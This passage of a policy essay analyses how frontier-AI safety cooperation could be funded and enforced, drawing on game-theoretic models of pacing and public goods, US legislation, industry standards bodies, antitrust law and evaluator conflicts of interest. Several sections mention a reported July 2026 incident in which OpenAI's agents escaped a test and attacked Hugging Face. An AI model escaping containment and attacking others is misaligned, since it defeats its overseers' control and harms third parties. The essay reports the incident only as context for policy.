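Matched safety research extends the agreement by more than six months because it makes the pause more valuable to both countries. Without matching, the follower would learn about safety at half the leader's rate. When it matches the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a three-year pause falls by about a third. When Gan applies that reduction to the payoffs, both countries have less to gain from cheating and will pay more for inspection. The agreement must also verify the safety research, but the benefit remains as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of inspection.

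A dominant funder could help here by paying for inspection as well as by threatening penalties. The model does not depend on who pays for inspection, so a funder that covered half the cost would have the same effect as halving it. Gan does not include outside penalties, but the same arithmetic suggests that a penalty worth 1 unit, on top of the return to a race, would extend the agreement to roughly month 30. It would be difficult to find anyone who could impose such a penalty on the United States and China.

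The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan chose illustrative payoffs and inspection costs and assumed that computing power doubles every six months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost of inspection. In a version with much higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart it, so its threat to do so is not credible. The more general finding, that a steady lead can hide a shrinking time to respond, depends much less on these numbers.

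### Whether the United States would punish its own developers

Detection achieves little unless someone is willing to act on it. The United States has most of the means to act, but so far it has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding".

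The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that their controls work, use an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. But the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own, and the results may be hard to compare. In the example's terms, the Accord hardly changes the payoffs, because a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no fine.

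On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering whether to require developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. It cannot create new penalties itself, and Democratic critics in Congress have objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

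The proposed Frontier Act would give the US government some power to punish developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to accept independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Suspension would be a severe sanction, but developers of less dangerous models would not face it for refusing to join a shared safety measure.

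By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president could still veto them. Congress may act sooner on chip exports, which would increase US leverage over Chinese developers before Congress had decided how to discipline American ones.

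Anthropic has promoted its own narrower bill. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act, CNA reported. Requiring a judge's order would make it harder for an administration to punish a company for political reasons, but it could delay action in an emergency.

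## The case for cooperation without a dominant funder

Subsidies and penalties both need an actor rich or powerful enough to apply them. Snidal argued in 1985 against the assumption that states cannot organise themselves without such an actor. If a few large states together gain more from a public good than it costs them, they can supply it jointly, even if many smaller states contribute nothing. A leader's decline may then improve cooperation, because states that used to let the leader pay now have more at stake and know that the good will disappear unless they pay.

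### A small group in place of a leader

In the four-developer example, a developer that joins alone loses 6 units, and two that join together lose 2 each. But three that join together gain 2 each, even if the fourth stays out. The fourth then gains 12 without joining, which the others may resent, but they are still better off than with no measure.

Suppose that one developer, the leader, received 11 of the 16 units that each joiner creates, while the other three split the remaining 5. The leader would join alone for a net gain of 1 after the cost of 10. The others would stay out and receive about 1.7 each, bringing the total gain for all four to 6. If the leader's share then fell until all four shares were equal, nobody would join alone. The total gain would fall to zero if each developer acted by itself, but it would rise to 24 if all four cooperated.

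Snidal's argument therefore shows only that the leader's decline may help cooperation. The comparison is also a little unfair to the leader. Each extra joiner is worth 11 to it, so it could pay each of the others about 8.4 to join and still profit.

Frontier AI fits Snidal's argument fairly well because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each has a visible effect on the outcome and would probably notice if another dropped out. However, each of the three cooperating developers would still prefer to be in the fourth's position, benefiting from the shared safety measures without contributing to them.

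### Repeated dealings and institutions

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explained how states might overcome the temptation to cheat. States deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats risks losing the others' cooperation later.

Suppose the four developers face the same choice every year, and each will never join again if any other drops out. A developer that drops out gets 12 instead of 6 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Let δ be what a unit of payoff next year is worth to the developer today. Staying in is then worth 6/(1 − δ), which is at least 12 if δ is 0.5 or more. In a group of only three, staying in is worth 2/(1 − δ) and dropping out is worth 8, so δ must be at least 0.75. A smaller group can hold together only if its members care more about the future. That is a problem if developers expect the race to be decided within a few years, because they will give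 little weight to cooperation after that.

Keohane also gave a large role to institutions. They make the rules explicit, help states find out who has broken them, and save states from negotiating every deal from scratch. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, which the World Trade Organization replaced in 1995, had no power to enforce its rules, but it helped governments cooperate by making clear what each could expect of the others. However, Stone and colleagues point out that in Keohane's account the dominant state provides the institutions. Cooperation can then outlast that state's dominance. Keohane's argument is less reassuring for AI, because no dominant state has yet built an institution for the others to inherit.

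Joanne Gowa replied to critics of hegemonic theory in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989). One critic, John Conybeare, had argued that a dominant state may have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker ones. Gowa answered that a dominant state also has a reputation to protect, and may hold back if it expects to deal with the same countries for a long time. Repeated dealings can therefore make a single leader more trustworthy, as well as help a group manage without one. Gowa agreed with the critics that members can often exclude non-contributors from the benefits of cooperation.

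### Why a larger leader may get a smaller coalition

Most of this debate drew on either Olson's one-off model of public goods or models of repeated dealings between two states. Stone and colleagues combined the two to study how cooperation changes as the leader grows.

In their model, the leader is the largest state. In each round it picks a coalition and tells every member how much effort, *a*, to make. A member of size *w* turns that effort into *w* × *a*ᵇ units of the public good, at a cost to itself of *a*ᶜ. Because *b* is below 1 and *c* is above 1, each extra unit of effort produces less and costs more than the one before. Every state enjoys the whole amount, including those outside the coalition. If the leader and the other members have a combined size of *S*, each member's payoff is

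*S* × *a*ᵇ − *a*ᶜ.

An outsider gets the same benefit and pays nothing. The coalition can punish a member that stops contributing only by producing nothing at all for *T* rounds, which hurts everyone. Each member therefore weighs the effort it would save in one round against what it would lose during the punishment. If δ is the value of a payoff one round later, a member will keep contributing only if its size is at least

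[(1 − δᵀ⁺¹) *a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ − (δ − δᵀ⁺¹) *S*] / (1 − δ).

This minimum rises as the leader demands more effort. Large and small members bear the same cost for a given effort, but a small member's withdrawal hardly changes the amount of the good in that round, so small members have more reason to withdraw.

The leader must also be willing to carry out the punishment. It could instead let the defector go and carry on with everyone else. Halting production is better for the leader only if the defector's size is at least

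(1 − δᵀ)(*S* − *a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ).

A member smaller than this knows that the others will go on without it, so it leaves.

In a worked example, the leader has a size of 0.86 and five other states have a combined size of 2.04. The other values are *b* = 0.80, *c* = 1.05, *T* = 2 and δ = 0.99. The table gives the two best coalitions for each of three ways of dividing the 2.04 among the five states.

| Sizes of the other five states | Coalition | Effort demanded | Total produced | Leader's payoff |
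|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.07, 0.25, 0.85, 0.85 | All five (chosen) | 13.89 | 23.79 | 7.955 |
| | All but the smallest | 13.99 | 23.77 | 7.808 |
| 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75, 0.85 | All five | 13.89 | 23.79 | 7.955 |
| | All but the smallest (chosen) | 14.98 | 25.12 | 7.958 |
| 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | All five (chosen) | 14.88 | 25.15 | 8.116 |
| | All but the smallest | 13.07 | 21.73 | 6.867 |

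In the top row, each member gives up about 15.8 to make the required effort. If the state of size 0.02 stops contributing, it keeps that 15.8 and loses only the 0.16 units of the good that it would have produced itself, so it gains about 15.7. It then loses about 15.7 over two rounds without the good, so any higher demand would make it stop contributing. The leader is also close to its limit. It loses 15.8 if it halts production for two rounds, but if it let the small state stop contributing, it would lose 0.16 in every later round, or 16.4 in all.

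In the second group of states, the leader gains very slightly by dropping the smallest state and asking more of the others, but total production rises by more than 5%. The state left out benefits from the larger amount without contributing.

The example keeps the leader's size fixed, so Stone and colleagues used simulations to vary it. They drew thousands of random groups of states with a combined size of 2 and increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. Where the other states were few and evenly spread in size, the average effort demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40, and contributors' share of the other states' combined size fell from 62% to 54%. Where small states predominated, effort rose from 1.80 to 2.86 and the share fell from 44% to 32%. A larger leader thus gathers a narrower coalition that contributes more.

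This happens partly because a larger leader gets more out of each unit of effort and so demands more. Such a leader also depends less on the others, which makes its threat to stop harder to believe. Stone and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes easier once a dominant power declines, so scholars should instead have been trying to explain how states cooperate under one.

In the paper's model, a large leader can compensate in two ways. If it would lose little by excluding non-contributors, it turns the public good into a club good, and every state then contributes. If it would lose too much, it can fund an institution that detects defectors sooner, which lets it demand more while keeping smaller members. The paper argues that the United States built open institutions after 1945 because it needed strong allies against the Soviet Union and could not shut them out.

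Two assumptions limit what the model implies for a dominant funder. It assumes that no member gains by supplying the good alone, which rules out Olson's privileged group, and that every member must make the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a leader free to set a separate quota for each state could do better for itself and bring everyone in. A funder that offers each developer a different subsidy has much the same freedom. The results therefore apply best to a dominant actor that sets one rule for all developers without paying them, such as a government that asks them all to run the same tests at their own expense.

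### When two rivals slow down on their own

Pacing is probably the hardest measure to sustain without a dominant funder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities exceed the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, λ, measures how likely a disaster is per unit of time.

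A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capabilities and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms pace, they advance together at speed *g* and face no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, this is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) for each unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow faster but may end at any time, which is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) when the hazard is constant. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

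λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth that the firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.2 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the hazard must be at least 0.10. With time measured in years, that is about a 9.5% chance of disaster per year. If safety advances at 0.8 of the maximum speed, the minimum hazard falls to 0.04, or about 3.9% per year.

There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. Below it, a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too, because by slowing down alone it would sacrifice the full benefit of its own progress. Above it, racing is so dangerous that slowing down pays even against such a rival. With the illustrative values α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the ranges are:

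| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Only racing can last | Either can last | Only pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | λ above 0.25 |
| 0.8 | λ below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.10 | λ above 0.10 |

In the middle range, both firms would usually prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. Both are safe if the rival then paces too, but if the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn from racing. Even that small difference is enough to make the leader race. Trust alone could change the outcome here, unlike in the four-developer example, because a firm that expects its rival to pace has good reason to pace too.

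A dominant funder could still help by paying for safety research, which would presumably speed up safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh take that speed, *g*, as given. At a hazard of 0.08, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 would make pacing possible where only racing could last before. The two firms might still race, though, and with a constant hazard *g* would have to exceed 0.84 to rule that out.

If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even near-maximum safety progress does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Faster safety research reduces what the firms gain by racing, but it also makes a race less dangerous, because their capabilities never get far beyond the threshold. A funder would therefore have to do more than pay for research. It might, for instance, bring the firms together and help each believe that the other will slow down.

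It might also pay for evaluators inside the companies. Developers usually have internal models that outsiders have not seen, so a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range pacing holds only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. With the values above, *g* = 0.8 and a discount rate of 0.3, a hazard of 0.06 allows a delay of up to about 2.7 years, but a hazard of 0.05 allows only about 1.3. Permanent outside evaluators would shorten the delay. The paper gives METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as an example of who could do this.

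The model has only two firms, and both know how fast safety is advancing and how dangerous it is to outrun it. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. A firm that put the hazard at 0.02 would race at either speed in the table, whatever its rival believed. The firms in the model also prefer to keep racing if capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit and leave them in danger for too long.

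### What developers have organised themselves

The main existing group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Members share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum helped set up a small grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. By mid-2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

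In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious body to test frontier models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, TechCentral reported, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

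OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of that month the body was named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to go ahead by themselves, Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is not clear whether they will keep Hassabis's funding plan. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, The National reported in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*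 (2026).

The companies can start sooner without government oversight, but they also lose much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, so they cannot save money by staying out. No law requires AI developers to join the planned Authority, and Hassabis's proposal did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The Authority could still supply the common tests that the White House Accord lacks. The Accord's signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

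Other agreements are broader but ask for less. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. But the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In December 2026, executives from six large technology companies attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. The National noted that these were not meant to shape future regulation. Both fit what Stone and colleagues would expect where no dominant state leads, although two examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

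Support for pacing has also grown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps, the first of which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and Hassabis soon did too.

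These endorsements may help persuade each developer that the others would slow down, which is what matters in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. But the letter also asks for government support, and Amodei's essay calls regulation the most effective method because it covers even companies that will not cooperate voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which opposes the idea, argues that the rules would burden new companies and benefit established ones such as Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much income at stake might hesitate to accuse its client of cheating.

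### The antitrust obstacle

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a pacing agreement could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. It would look much like a cartel, since in both cases competitors agree to offer customers less than they could. Its purpose would be different, but any cartel could claim to be acting for safety. Congress has relaxed the rules for joint research, but the firm thinks this gives pacing agreements only partial protection.

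AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the request, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

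Officials have been more open to narrower forms of cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. In 2014, the two agencies set a precedent by telling companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably exchange joint test results in the same way, as long as they did not discuss prices or business plans. But Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection.

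A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Department reopened this service in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a business review letter it had issued in 1987, as Lent and Schwartz note in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026). Such a letter also would not stop customers or competitors from suing. At least one lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

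Developers could try to avoid antitrust liability by never making an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and races if it sees the other race. American courts do not usually treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. But the developers would need to see each other's internal progress, and if they arranged to share that information, a court might find that they had made an agreement. A law that required pacing would largely remove this risk, because developers would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, but they would then depend on a government to impose and enforce it.

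## The case against depending on a dominant funder

Whoever pays for a safety agreement or enforces it gains influence over its terms. Sceptics argue that this influence damages the cooperation the funder is paying for.

### Who writes the rules

Conybeare argues in *Public Goods, Prisoners' Dilemmas and the International Political Economy* (1984) that a dominant state may do best by exploiting weaker ones. Tariffs are the standard example. If a country buys much of the world's supply of a good and puts a tariff on it, foreign producers have few other customers, so they cut their prices to keep selling. They then bear part of the tariff, and the country can gain even though the world as a whole loses. A small country cannot do this because its purchases hardly affect the price.

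The power to punish creates a similar opportunity in the example with four developers. A penalty of 6.1 was enough to make all four join, and each ended with a payoff of 6. Suppose the dominant power raises the penalty to 16.1 and adds a condition that lowers each member's payoff by 10, such as handing over technical secrets. If all four comply, each ends with −4, which is worse than having no measure. But a developer that refuses while the others comply gets −4.1, so nobody refuses. A subsidy is safer in this respect, because a developer that holds out never ends below zero.

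Gowa replied to Conybeare that a dominant state has a reputation to protect. That is less reassuring in AI if the dominant state expects the race to end soon, since a bad reputation would have little time to hurt it. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power may set and enforce standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. Those standards could still make everyone safer, but other states would have reason to see them as trade policy.

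In the United States, critics worry more about regulatory capture, in which AI companies would gain control over their regulators and write the government's rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He repeated the charge after Amodei called for pacing. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending" they needed permission.

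On the economic part of the charge, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. For instance, a $10 million audit would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 million a year, but only 0.02% if it earns $50 billion. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. These are opinion pieces, and their evidence about Anthropic's motives is circumstantial, but a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue whatever the motive.

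A size threshold addresses much of this. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complained that opponents called one bill an attack on open-source AI even though in practice it did not restrict open models and imposed expensive requirements on closed frontier developers. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) argued more broadly that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

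Amodei's latest proposals would also bind his own company. In a post on 30 November 2026, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. The government could then block a dangerous model's release, and even its training, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If so, the company has already given up development time without making its rivals do the same.

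The critics are most persuasive on the question of who does the testing, which a threshold does not settle. Hot Air complains that the likely evaluators come from a small circle of organisations with financial and personal links to Anthropic. A government that licensed only those organisations would give one company's associates considerable influence over its competitors, even if every test were honest.

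### Scrutiny that runs on AI wealth

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that helped start it and gave it $36 million in November 2025. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

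Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to Townhall. The next wave of donations will depend much more directly on AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger estimated that donors would give around $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of those assets annually, though he said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient.

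Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, so some of this money may arrive late or never.

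Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI developers increasingly depends on what those developers are worth. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion, all of it in one developer's shares, and gives away 5% a year. If an evaluator it supports finds a serious flaw in the developer's main model and the share price falls by 20%, the fund loses $2 billion, or four years of grants. The evaluator can work this out before it publishes, so the prospect of that loss could discourage it from publishing even if nobody at the fund threatens it.

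Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack was a weak test of this conflict of interest, because the company being investigated was OpenAI. A damaging report on Anthropic, paid for by people who hold Anthropic shares, would be a better test. After a favourable report on Anthropic, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether the evaluator had been equally strict with both companies.

The critics have already raised this concern about METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that some of METR's funding comes from Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These links are a reason to want other evaluators as well, but they are not evidence that METR has ever softened a finding.

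Berger's defence is that the alternatives are worse. He said governments move too slowly and their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, while companies should not regulate themselves. Chatham House, a London research institute, similarly says that most regulators cannot hire enough technical staff or examine frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or voluntarily show them. Berger also rejected the label "Anthropic Foundation" for Coefficient and described the donors from Anthropic as a collection of individuals. They may well disagree about safety, but their shares will still gain or lose value together.

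Linking safety funding to AI wealth has some advantage. A fund that holds AI shares grows when AI companies do well, which is probably also when their models are becoming more powerful and need more scrutiny. But the fund would shrink after a serious accident, when investigators would have the most work to do.

### Whether others give less because the leader gives

A leader that pays for a safety measure may replace money that others would have spent, which economists call crowding out. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, for example, Little Atlantis stops buying defence because Big Atlantis has already bought enough.

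The same thing can happen with a fund for joint testing. Suppose a smaller funder values the first dollar of testing at $1.50 and each further dollar at steadily less, falling to $1 when the total budget reaches $50 million and to 50 cents at $100 million. On its own, this funder spends $50 million. If a larger funder gives $50 million as a gift, the smaller one spends nothing, and the budget stays at $50 million. But if the larger funder instead matches each dollar, a dollar of testing costs the smaller one only 50 cents, and it keeps paying until the budget reaches $100 million.

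| Leader's offer | Leader pays | Smaller funder pays | Total budget | Smaller funder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Gift of 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Dollar-for-dollar match | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If the leader offers its $50 million as a matching grant instead of an unconditional gift, the budget doubles. But the smaller funder would prefer the gift, so it has reason to wait and see whether the leader will give the money without a match.

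The little evidence from AI philanthropy points the other way. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives the year's total as just over $1 billion, so other donors supplied roughly a fifth. Coefficient had spent years building up staff and expertise in choosing grants, which made it easier for newcomers to give. Large donors can attract others in this way, which the simple model leaves out.

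The figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so the share for AI safety could be quite different. They also don't show what these donors would have done with their money if Coefficient had not existed. Some might have started rival foundations with different views about which safety research matters.

Berger described something close to crowding out when Smith asked why Coefficient did not spend more on protecting American democracy. He said this was partly because the cause was less neglected than others. That reasoning is sensible for a single donor that wants its money to go as far as possible. But if other donors apply it to AI safety, each large grant from Coefficient will make the field look less neglected, and some of those donors will give elsewhere.

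### The rival organisation in Shanghai

Other states may not only withhold money from an arrangement led by one power but also set up their own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China had proposed the organization a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026).

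WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and describes the project as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system. WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Almost any government could accept aims this broad, and they fall far short of an agreement to test models or slow development.

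Accounts differ on whether WAICO is a rival bloc. The newsletter axrlab describes it as an intentional counter to American and European interests and predicts that it will never gain global legitimacy. But Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. It reports that he also said AI governance could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, which suggests that some members joined because they wanted a voice. China might also have created such a body however the United States had behaved.

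Chatham House thinks the rivalry between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. In its account, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty, because it could regulate the industry at home and currently prefers to shield it. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its developers' confidential model weights and training processes. Each side also fears the other will reach superintelligence first and gain an advantage nobody could match.

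Other countries do little to break the deadlock. Developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology, and many middle powers care more about keeping their access to it than about strict rules. The United States is also organising allies through Pax Silica, a coalition focused on supply-chain security and economic advantage, while China strengthens its own parallel institutions. Chatham House concludes that durable governance may come only after a crisis, when governments stand to lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating.

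This is a serious problem for any state that wants to lead the whole world, but two blocs could still achieve something separately. Suppose that two of the four developers in the example belong to each bloc, and each bloc's leader pays each of its own two developers the subsidy of 6.1. All four then join, and each leader pays 12.2. Neither leader has to rely on the other's money or sit on the other's committees. However, each might prefer to let the other bloc pay, and the arrangement does not work for measures that require one side to inspect the other's models.

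A foundation is less likely to provoke a rival bloc, but it has no democratic mandate. Berger told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in supporting causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote. That is a good reason for a foundation to pay for unfashionable research, but a much weaker reason to let one set conditions for an entire industry.

### Boards, formulas and endowments

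An endowment is the most direct way to make evaluators less dependent on their funder. The funder hands over a large sum upfront, gives up any right to take it back, and lets independent trustees invest it. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $900 million to provide $36 million annually, the size of Redwood's grant. That is small compared with the fortunes Anthropic's listing has created. But the trustees would have to sell any AI shares they received, or the evaluator's income would still depend on the companies it was evaluating. In the earlier example, a fund with only 5% of its money in the developer's shares would lose $100 million instead of $2 billion.

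A shared board can separate voting power from funding. A funder might pay 80% of the costs but hold only two of nine seats, with the other seats going to smaller funders, scientists and governments. The funder could not dictate the tests, but it could still refuse to renew its funding, so an endowment would make the board much stronger.

The board's charter also has to be difficult to change, because a funder that can abolish the board keeps some of the control it appears to have given up. Anthropic's own safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees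 might do this if the trustees wanted to delay a model for further tests.

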